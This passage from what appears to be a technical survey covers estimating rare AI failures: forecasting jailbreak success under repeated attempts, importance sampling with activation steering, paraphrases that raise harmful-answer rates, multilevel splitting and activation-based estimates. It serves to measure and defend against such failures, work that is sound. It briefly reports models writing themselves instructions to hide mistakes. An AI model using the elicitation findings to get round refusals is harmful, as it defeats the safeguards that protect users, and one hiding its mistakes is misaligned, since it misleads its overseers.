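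The other end of the distribution, where prompts rarely succeed, matters when attackers repeat the same request. For any single prompt with probability p of success per attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially as k grows. But for several models, the average success rate over many prompts approaches 100% much more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens when enough prompts have a p close to zero. The easy prompts succeed early, so the hardest determine the later pace. Llama 3 8B had no such group of hard prompts, and its success rate approached 100% faster than any power law. An analyst should look at the whole distribution of p before extending a curve that fitted another model.

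### Conditions that extrapolation cannot check

Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer ones would have taken millions or billions of queries. They think the method would work for larger deployments, but the further a forecast extends, the more chances there are for the trend to change. They also assumed that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

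Real queries are also correlated. When a trick for getting round a model's refusals spreads online, thousands of users may send nearly the same words. The ten highest scores in an evaluation may also come from ten versions of one request, and these support the line much less than ten unrelated requests would. An analyst can group similar queries and use only the highest score in each group, but must then also count exposure in groups rather than individual queries.

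Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem for the forecast. It applies to n random draws, but an attacker keeps what works and improves on it, and may find a query in a few hundred attempts that random sampling would not produce in a billion. A direct search for the worst query is more informative about this threat, although it may find queries that nobody would ever send.

Some mechanisms start only beyond a certain scale. In the earlier retry storm example, an engineer who extrapolated from the slowest response times recorded at 400 requests a second would see no sign that the service can stay overloaded after a shock at 700 requests a second.

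Jones and colleagues suggest using the method after release too. An operator would track the highest p so far and refit the line as queries arrive. This would correct a drifting forecast but could give the operator no warning of a sudden change in mechanism.

### From smaller models to larger ones

Developers would also like to extrapolate from existing models to the next one. The debate about this has mostly concerned abilities rather than misbehaviour. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). On some tasks, scores were no better than chance up to a certain model size and then rose sharply.

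Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that the jump might be a product of the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that all-or-nothing scores jumped while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly. For example, suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and each is right independently with probability q. As q rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

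Neither side has settled the matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues, who found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until training loss falls to a threshold, even under continuous measures. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions another explanation, that larger models simply get better at using examples in the prompt and at following instructions. A smooth underlying curve helps with risk estimation only if somebody measures it. A ten-step attack does its harm when all ten steps succeed, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and it can still rise from almost zero within one model generation.

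*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on puzzles in Korean. Models scored near zero until training used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, after which scores rose sharply, so the smaller models' final answers alone gave almost no basis for extrapolation. A straight-line fit to the smaller models' results on each step correctly predicted how well larger models would do on every step except the last. Because that step was simple division, the researchers suspect that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps, rather than that a new ability had appeared.

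Newer forecasting methods try to find a measurable signal before performance jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several, but warns that simple extrapolation from smaller models remains unreliable. One method, PassUntil, samples a model's answers until one is right, so it can distinguish a success rate of one in 100,000 from zero. This is close to measuring an elicitation probability. Another method forecasts the next model's training loss and uses it to estimate performance. If performance has a tipping point, though, this estimate requires at least one model that has already passed it, or a related task with an earlier tipping point.

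Extreme value theory does not justify extrapolating from earlier models to a new one, because successive models are not independent draws from one distribution. A developer may have only four or five earlier generations to plot, each trained differently. Misbehaviour also need not follow model size. For example, the rate at which OpenAI's models wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes fell eightfold from one flagship to the next. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the accuracy of their forecasts did not change steadily with size either. Within the Gemma 3 family, the worst underestimate was 55-fold for the smallest model, 5-fold for the next and 246-fold for the largest. Even a small evaluation of the new model is therefore usually a better starting point than a curve through its predecessors.

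## Sampling so that the rare event becomes common

Analysts who can run a system at will can sample under conditions that make failures common and then correct for the bias. They can also divide the path to a failure into stages, estimate the probability of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiply those probabilities.

Estimating a rare event's probability by waiting for it to occur takes many draws. If the probability P is estimated as the fraction of N independent draws in which the event occurs, the relative variance of the estimate is (1 − P)/(NP), as Cérou and Guyader note in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014). The square root of this is the typical relative error. A 10% error requires about 100 occurrences of the event, which takes about a million draws if the probability is one in 10,000 and 100 billion if it is one in a billion.

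### Correcting a biased sample

Importance sampling replaces the system's own distribution of outcomes, p, with a proposal, q, in which the event is common. Let h(x) be 1 if outcome x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The analyst draws N outcomes from q and gives each failure a weight that undoes the bias:

estimate = (1/N) × the sum of w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

A failure that q makes 1,000 times more likely therefore counts for a thousandth as much. The expected value of each term is the sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over all outcomes. The q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of p(x)h(x), which is P. The estimate is therefore right on average for any proposal that can produce every failure the system can produce.

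Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer to a certain query once in 10,000 attempts. An altered version gives harmful answers half the time, in the same proportions to one another as before, so each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 draws from the altered version are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000. Its relative error is about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need five million draws to match that.

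The best possible proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the system does. Every weight would then equal P, so a single draw would give P. But calculating that weight requires already knowing P, so in practice analysts look for the closest proposal they can sample from.

### How a poor proposal hides a failure

The same example gives a badly wrong estimate if the assistant can fail in two ways, A and B. Each has a probability of 5 in 100,000, but the altered version produces A half the time and B only once in a million answers. With 500 draws, the analyst will see about 250 cases of A and almost certainly none of B. She will estimate the total probability of failure at 5 in 100,000, half the true figure, with an apparent error of only 4.5%.

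About one in 2,000 such experiments will produce a case of B. That case has a weight of 50, so it raises the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high. The average over many experiments is still correct, but hardly any single experiment comes close to it, and the variance is 25 times that of plain sampling. If the altered version could never produce B, even the average would be wrong. Cérou and Guyader warn of this danger when an event has two or more equally likely routes, because analysts often design the altered version around one of them.

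Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that an accurate estimate generally takes about e^D draws. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal q is from the ideal one. To calculate it, one divides each failure's probability under the ideal proposal by its probability under q, then averages the logarithm of this ratio over the system's failures. In the example, e^D is 10,000 for plain sampling, where the ratio is always 1/P, and 2 for the good proposal. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* restates their bounds, which show that a sample much smaller than e^D usually gives too low an estimate.

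The bounds are sharp only when the ratio is similar for most failures. With routes A and B, e^D is only about 700, but it takes around a million draws to see one case of B. The analyst can't rely on the spread of her weights to detect this problem, because it doesn't include outcomes she hasn't drawn. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes how rare, very large weights can dominate the variance, and gives a case where the variance is infinite although D is finite.

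### Harmful answers that appear after thousands of attempts

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to five language models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 313 harmful queries from a public test set, without any tricks to get round refusals. A judge, another language model, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. They first took one "greedy" answer per query, for which the software always picks the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers per query at random:

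| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from 5 queries to about 232. The models' ranking can also change. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per query.

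False alarms by the judge may inflate these figures. If it wrongly marked one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of queries would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model always refused. But the judge found a harmful answer for only 17.9% of queries to Olmo-3-7B. If it is equally reliable on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, its mistakes account for at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points.

### Building the proposal

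Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes too much computation for routine use, so Angell and colleagues built a proposal distribution by steering the model, that is, shifting its internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but they are less like the ones the original model would give, so the importance weights vary more.

Two further settings keep the proposal close to the original model. The first mixes the two models' probabilities at each token, giving the original a share α and the steered model a share 1 − α. Anything the original can generate therefore remains possible, but this guarantee is weak for long answers because the largest possible weight after T tokens is (1/α)^T, or about a million for 20 tokens when α is one half. The second setting is a switching point, after which the original model generates the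 rest of the answer. The two probabilities are then identical, so the weight stops changing. With a switch after five tokens and the same α, no weight can exceed 32.

The researchers chose all three settings by the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal closest to the ideal one. They sampled trial answers under randomly chosen settings φ and weighted the harmful ones. They then picked the settings with the lowest value of

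−(1/k) × the sum of w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ) ln q_φ(xᵢ),

where k is the number of trial answers, the weights correct for the random settings, and q_φ(x) is the probability of answer x under the settings being scored. The formula rewards settings that make the original model's most typical harmful answers likely, rather than settings that produce the most harm.

Suppose a trial yields two harmful answers, and the weights show that the original gives the first three times as often as the second. One group of settings gives each answer a probability of 2%. Another gives the first a probability of 0.1% and the second 30%, so it produces harm more than seven times as often. The first group still has the better (lower) score, 3.9 against 5.5 when the weights are scaled to add up to one, because the second group would rarely produce the first answer, which has the larger weight. Angell and colleagues chose the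 settings this way using 10% of the queries, then used the same settings for all of them.

### What the comparison could check

For each query, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the chosen proposal, and most of the weighted estimates agreed well with the results of 10,000 plain draws. Across their experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain sampling, and they report that 500 draws can estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The 10- to 20-fold reduction is far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the idealised example, probably because real weights vary widely.

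10,000 plain draws are also too few to check the estimates for the rarest answers. When the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, the draws contain one on average, and the estimate from them has a relative error of about 100%. The researchers also left out queries for which the plain draws contained no harmful answer, so estimates far below one in 10,000 remain largely unchecked. For one query to Phi-4, the method gave a probability of 5 in a trillion. A proposal that misses one way of producing a harmful answer usually gives too low an estimate, so estimates this small are less trustworthy than those around one in 1,000.

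Angell and colleagues also tested importance sampling on harmless but leading questions. They used 20 questions for each trait to estimate how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

The tests covered only single exchanges and no reasoning models. An analyst could in principle extend the method to a conversation by multiplying the weights from each turn, but this also increases their variation. If the turns are independent and the average squared weight is 2 for each, the average squared weight for the whole conversation reaches 1,024 after ten turns, and the number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

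### The same question in other words

An accurate estimate for one wording of a query may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each query, without asking it to look for weaknesses. The model refused to paraphrase four queries, which left 309 queries and 7,725 paraphrases. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst paraphrase.

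Part of such a gap may come from an underestimate for the original wording, and the worst of 25 paraphrases is extreme because it was selected as the worst. But plain sampling confirmed the effect. With 100 answers to each of 100 queries, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of their worst paraphrases. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

The worst wording can also account for most of the average risk. If users chose equally among the 25 paraphrases of the xenophobia question and the other 24 never led to harm, the average risk would still be 1.1%. An estimate based on the original wording alone would be more than 80,000 times too low.

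To forecast the risk from new queries, Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrases for evaluation and treated the other 70% as a deployment. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation queries whose risk is no higher than a threshold τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts matched the deployment set well, but the test was easy. The split was random, so nearly every question had paraphrases in both the evaluation and deployment sets; the chance that all 25 paraphrases of a question fell into the deployment set was about one in 7,500. The researchers also took F directly from the evaluation data instead of fitting a tail by extreme value theory, so their forecast for any threshold above the highest risk in that data is zero.

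### One in a billion as nine steps of one in ten

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a proposal that produces failures directly. Cérou and Guyader trace it to work in the 1950s on particles passing through matter and on the shapes of polymer molecules. The analyst needs a score S(x) that rises as the system comes closer to failure, and a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to the failure level. The probability of failure is the product

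P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂, given S ≥ L₁) × … up to the failure level.

An event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine levels, each with a 0.1 probability of being reached once the previous one has been. The analyst draws 1,000 samples, called particles, and keeps the roughly 100 that reach the first level. She copies these until she has 1,000 again, then makes random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it back below the level. She repeats this at each level and multiplies the fractions that reached each one to estimate the event's probability.

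Under ideal conditions, each step is a small plain-sampling problem with a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The nine steps together have a relative variance of about 0.081, or a relative error of about 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion draws to match that error. Equal steps give the lowest variance. Replacing three steps of 0.1 with one of 0.001 would raise their contribution to the relative variance from 0.027 to 0.999. According to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), the relative variance approaches −ln(P)/n as the number of levels grows, where n is the number of particles. In this example, that would cut the error to about 14%, though more levels take more computation.

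An analyst rarely knows in advance where to put the levels. Adaptive splitting sets each level from the current particles, for example at the score that the best tenth have reached. Cérou and Guyader proved that with many particles this is as precise as using the best fixed levels. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that the estimate is unbiased if every new particle is a fresh, exact draw from above the level. In practice, new particles are altered copies of existing ones, and they remain too similar if too few changes are made.

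The score matters even more, because splitting needs intermediate levels on the way to the rare event. If an attacker wants a secret password, a score that counts correct characters provides those levels. With a score that is 1 for the whole password and 0 for anything else, splitting becomes plain sampling. Splitting can also miss a way of failing that scores badly at first, because the particles that would lead to it may die out at the early levels.

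### Splitting applied to neural networks

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used adaptive splitting to estimate how often a network makes errors when its inputs vary at random within set limits. They first tried it on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal proofs had already shown that 172 of 500 claims about this network had counterexamples and the other 328 had none. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the counterexamples to 8 of the 172 claims. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, usually in about three seconds per claim, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

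They then tested image classifiers by adding random disturbances to the pixels and scoring each result by how close the network came to ranking a wrong label above the correct one. Splitting's estimates matched those from plain sampling wherever errors were common enough to check, including on a network with about two million parameters. Larger images and rarer errors required more changes per particle.

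The estimates also gave information that a verdict of safe or unsafe would not. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier through training meant to protect it against disturbances of up to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The training also reduced errors under disturbances of up to 0.2. But under disturbances of up to 0.3, errors became more common again after about 20 rounds.

If no failure is possible, adaptive splitting never finishes, because the levels keep moving towards failure without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stopped and reported zero once the running estimate fell below a chosen floor, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in the digit experiment. Such a zero is meaningful only if the particles explored the inputs properly, and plain sampling cannot confirm that at such low probabilities.

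In a recent successor, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) worked with whole texts. They studied how often a small model trained on simple children's stories writes something very hard to read. They made difficult text gradually more common by multiplying each text's probability by e^(−λφ), where φ is a readability score and λ sets the strength and direction of the bias. To sample from the altered distribution, they repeatedly cut a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected it by a rule that preserves that distribution. They then combined the results for several values of λ and removed the bias.

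This method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling did, using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain stories. Many of the hardest texts were strings of repeated syllables, unlike anything in the training stories, yet the model gave them fairly high probabilities. The estimates in the far tail were less reliable. Some changed by almost 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so they are probably right only to an order of magnitude. The method requires no access to the model's weights, but it requires a score that changes smoothly. For behaviour that is almost always absent, such as a severe harm, researchers would first have to construct a smoother score that tracks it.

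### Finding failures and measuring their rate

Red teams also make failures common, but they usually don't keep the weights needed to turn the failures they find into a rate. Adaptive stress testing, for example, searches a simulator for the most likely path to a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the search chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generators rather than controlling the aircraft directly. It earns a reward for reaching a failure and for keeping the path probable.

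The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, while plain sampling with the same computing time found none. The 18% is the share of starting situations from which the search succeeded, not the probability of a collision. In a separate simulation of about six million encounters with a later version of ACAS X, 0.017% led to a near collision.

It is also hard to compare systems using the results of a search. Lee and colleagues looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not, and then for the reverse. They found 28 paths from 10 starting situations on which only ACAS X failed, and 39 paths from 22 starting situations on which only TCAS failed. TCAS therefore looks 39% worse if we count paths and 120% worse if we count starting situations. Direct simulations also favoured ACAS X, with 17% to 54% fewer near collisions depending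 on the set of encounters.

Finding nothing in any such search doesn't show that the probability of failure is zero. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in the 82 situations where their search found no near collision, either none was reachable or the search missed it. An empty result can still be evidence if analysts know how good the search is. If it finds 80% of the failures their colleagues have planted, an empty result divides the odds that a similar failure exists by five. It is much weaker evidence against failures unlike the planted ones.

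Importance sampling allows a firmer statement if a fixed share of the draws comes from the unaltered system. If that share is a tenth, 10,000 draws include about 1,000 ordinary tests. If none of the draws fails, the rule of three then puts the failure rate below 3 in 1,000, however badly the proposal was chosen. That bound is ten times weaker than the one from 10,000 ordinary tests, but the analyst accepts it in exchange for the chance to find rare failures.

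Another objection is that many failures found by a search would never occur in use. Lee and colleagues describe several of the failures they found as operationally very rare, such as one in which the pilot first steers hard against the system's instruction. Their simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful, so some of these paths are even less likely in practice than in the simulator. The objection is a good reason not to treat the number of failures found as a failure rate, but it doesn't apply to an estimate that weights each failure by how often it would occur.

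Such an estimate must weight the inputs as well as the outputs. Angell and colleagues corrected for the steering, but their 313 queries were not a sample of what users ask. A query with a 28% risk of a harmful answer that makes up one in a billion requests adds 0.28 harmful answers per billion requests, while a query with a one-in-a-million risk that makes up 1% of requests adds 10.

If an attacker chooses the inputs, they should not be weighted by their frequency in ordinary use. Webb and colleagues point out that the closest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are, and that their method can miss one that is rare enough. A search is better suited to that threat, and it can also reveal design faults that engineers should fix however rarely they occur. In encounters with three aircraft, Lee and colleagues found cases in which ACAS X gave all three the same climb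 rate to follow, because its coordination messages work only between pairs. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. An analyst who does want a rate needs a proposal distribution that covers each route to failure found by the search.

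## Estimating from a model's internals without an example

The sampling methods described so far work only if the search eventually reaches a failure. For some systems no feasible search would, yet the probability of failure is easy to estimate. Suppose a program outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a particular code. The codes behave like random numbers, so a random input gives any particular code with a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁻⁷⁷. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses this example to show that estimating a probability can be easier than finding a case.

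The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they did this work, wants to do the same for neural networks. It aims to use a network's structure to estimate how often the network would produce a catastrophic output, even when nobody can find an input that produces one.

### Twenty features at once

In ARC's toy case, a detector takes 20 measurements of each action a model suggests and flags the action as catastrophic only if all 20 are too high. For each measurement, researchers find a feature inside the model, a pattern of activity that pushes the measurement up. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, and the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The researchers could estimate how often each feature is active from a few thousand inputs, but they would need about 10⁴⁰ random inputs, on average, to observe the catastrophe itself.

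The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the features are independent. If the 20 features always fired together, the probability would be 1%. A much weaker correlation can also make the estimate far too low. Suppose one input in a million contains a trigger that independently activates each feature with 90% probability. All 20 are then active on 12% of the inputs with the trigger, so the overall probability is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 33 orders of magnitude higher than the estimate.

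The trigger would be hard to detect with ordinary measurements. It raises each feature's rate from 1% to 1.00009%, and the correlation between any two features is only about 0.00008. Measuring one of these correlations with an error as small as the correlation itself would take about 150 million inputs. An analyst who multiplies small probabilities therefore needs a reason to believe, based on how the network computes the features, that they have no common cause.

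### Following a distribution through the layers

A neural network computes its output in layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are its activations. ARC describes a simple way to estimate a tail probability from them:

1. Describe the inputs by a probability distribution.
2. Work out the distribution of the activations after the first layer, and replace it with the closest member of a simple family, such as the Gaussian (normal) distributions.
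3. Repeat this for each later layer, treating the detector as extra layers at the end.
4. Read off the probability that the last distribution gives to the output "catastrophic".

This method doesn't require running the model on any inputs, but each replacement discards information, especially about the tails. For example, many networks use a step called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a standard Gaussian value goes in, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 3 with a probability of about 4 in a million. The real output exceeds 3 with a probability of 1,350 in a million, so after one step the approximation underestimates the probability by a factor of more than 300.

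Errors in different layers can also be related. Suppose a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer computes the same function again and checks that the answers agree. They always will, but an approximation too simple to capture how the first answer depends on the input treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% probability of agreement.

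Modelling all the layers together would fix this example, but ARC points out a further problem. Suppose a function is equally likely to flag none of its N possible inputs or exactly one, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of the share flagged is 1/(2N), but any estimate based on a distribution of real inputs is zero until somebody finds the flagged one. ARC therefore expects that a workable method will track summary figures, such as averages and correlations, that need not match any real set of inputs.

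### Four methods on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested how well such ideas work on real but very small language models. They used transformers (the usual design for language models) with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The event was a particular token being the model's most probable next token. They always took the most probable token, so the only randomness was in the input.

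The researchers drew inputs from eight distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish words and fragments of Python code. They drew each token independently of the others, so the "English" inputs were strings of unrelated words. They finished developing their methods on four distributions before testing on the other four, and the results were similar.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could make about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many plain samples, a target with probability 10⁻⁵ has about an even chance of appearing at least once, and one with probability 10⁻⁹ has about one chance in 15,000.

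They compared four methods. All use the target's logit, the score that the model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities.

- Independent-token importance sampling (ITGIS) makes tokens more common at each position if they tend to raise the target's logit, but still draws each position separately.
- Random-walk importance sampling (MHIS) changes one token of an input at a time and favours whole inputs with a high target logit. It can therefore find combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens match.
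- Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) recombines parts of the activations the model produced on ordinary inputs.
- Gaussian logit difference (GLD) fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and reads off how often the gap closes.

The first two need to find inputs that produce the target. The other two extrapolate from activations and need no such input.

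### How n samples become n²

QLD records the model's last activations for each of n ordinary inputs and rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each set of activations into a part a, along one direction chosen for its importance to the target, and a remainder b. If a and b are independent, the a from any input could equally well have occurred with the b from any other, so the n inputs give n² combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target.

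In a small example, a and b are single numbers, and the target appears when their sum is at least 11. Four inputs give the pairs (1, 1), (2, 6), (5, 1) and (6, 4), whose sums are 2, 8, 6 and 10, so plain sampling gives an estimate of zero. Pairing each a with each b gives 16 combinations, of which 5 + 6 and 6 + 6 reach 11, so QLD's estimate is 2/16, or 12.5%. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so a computer can count them quickly in a sorted list instead of checking every combination.

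The gain is greatest when a and b contribute equally to the target. In an idealised case with Gaussian values, QLD then needs about 1/√p inputs to detect an event of probability p, or about 32,000 for an event at 10⁻⁹. If b matters twice as much as a, it needs about 100,000. If only one of them matters, recombining doesn't help, and QLD needs a billion inputs, the same as plain sampling.

In the four-input example, a and b have zero correlation but may still be dependent. Perhaps b is never 6 when a is above 2, in which case the true probability is zero. Rescaling the activations removes correlations but not this kind of dependence.

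### How close the estimates came

Scoring estimates of very small probabilities takes some care. Under squared error, estimating 10⁻⁶ when the truth is 10⁻⁹ costs about the same as being 10% out when the truth is 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting what they really believe. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4 and one ten times too low costs 6.7, so the loss punishes underestimates more. The average losses were:

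| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant represents plain sampling, which can't tell the targets apart. Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD on average, and GLD was barely better than the constant. ITGIS was best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. QLD's advantage over the constant was smaller on larger models. It was almost gone on hexadecimal inputs to the four-layer model, where QLD's loss was 2.43 and the constant's was 2.48.

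None of these methods was accurate in absolute terms. The best average loss for the four-layer model was 1.48, which is what an estimator would get if every estimate were 11 times too high or nearly 4 times too low. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than usual, it improved but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling. They conclude that the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

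Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton also adjusted the estimates using true probabilities, which users of these methods would not have because they are trying to estimate them. The loss is undefined when an estimate is zero, and many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates x through a fitted curve, axᶜ + b. They chose a, b and c using the true probabilities of the other targets.

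### Scoring an estimate of zero

In a 2026 paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu replace both the score and the method. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, one zero among hundreds of good estimates makes the average infinite. Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, is

p^(α−2) × the integral from p to q of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero, and the factor in front gives the same relative error about the same loss at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. The setting α controls how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. When ε = 0 and α = 2, the formula reduces to the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where a missed danger matters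 far more than a false alarm.

The loss for an estimate of zero depends on the choice of ε. With the ε used at α = 2, the loss is about 3,000 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million if it is 10⁻⁵. A method that often returns zero can therefore have a very large average loss even if its other estimates are good.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's new method applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. They run 65,536 ordinary inputs, rescale the last activations as QLD does, and fit a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target becomes the model's top output when the score reaches zero. At each level, they keep about 40% of the 2,000 particles, copy them, and move the copies around within the fitted distribution. An event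 with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

This avoids searching for an input and no longer treats a and b as interchangeable between inputs. But the estimate is now a probability under the fitted distribution, and it may include activations that don't correspond to any text.

They tested it on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions, after fixing a bug in the public QLD code that had made QLD look worse. The average losses, which are not comparable with those in the previous table, were:

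| Model and setting | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers, α = 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, α = 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

Importance sampling, which did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, does worst here, largely because it often returned zero for the rarest targets and no fitted curve corrected the zeros. Of the other two methods, splitting wins or ties when overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, and QLD wins when underestimates are penalised more. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, so it seldom incurs the heavier penalty. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its estimates are sometimes far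 too low. Multiplying them by ten as a precaution wouldn't correct the ones that are thousands of times too low.

Those very low estimates seem to come from the fitted distribution rather than from bad luck in sampling. Five runs on the same target gave nearly identical answers, so repetition does not reveal the error. In a test on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, a Gaussian fit gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 targets. The heavy-tailed fit that Parulekar and Liu used reduced this to one target, and a fit that also allowed extreme values to occur together reduced it to zero. Twelve targets is a small sample, but this is the pattern to expect if the low estimates come from ignoring dependence between extreme values.

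The method also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per target. Its advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, because the "true" probabilities are estimates. A target at 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5, although it still did better on the rarest of the remaining targets.

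### Beating sampling on untrained networks

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the first clear win for estimates that involve no sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a step such as ReLU. The researchers set the weights at random, did no training, and estimated the network's average output over Gaussian inputs from the weights alone.

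Like the method above, their algorithm passes a distribution through the layers, but it tracks higher cumulants as well as the mean and spread. These are numbers that describe how the distribution departs from a Gaussian, such as its lopsidedness. In the ReLU example, they carry some of the information about the tail that the Gaussian approximation lost.

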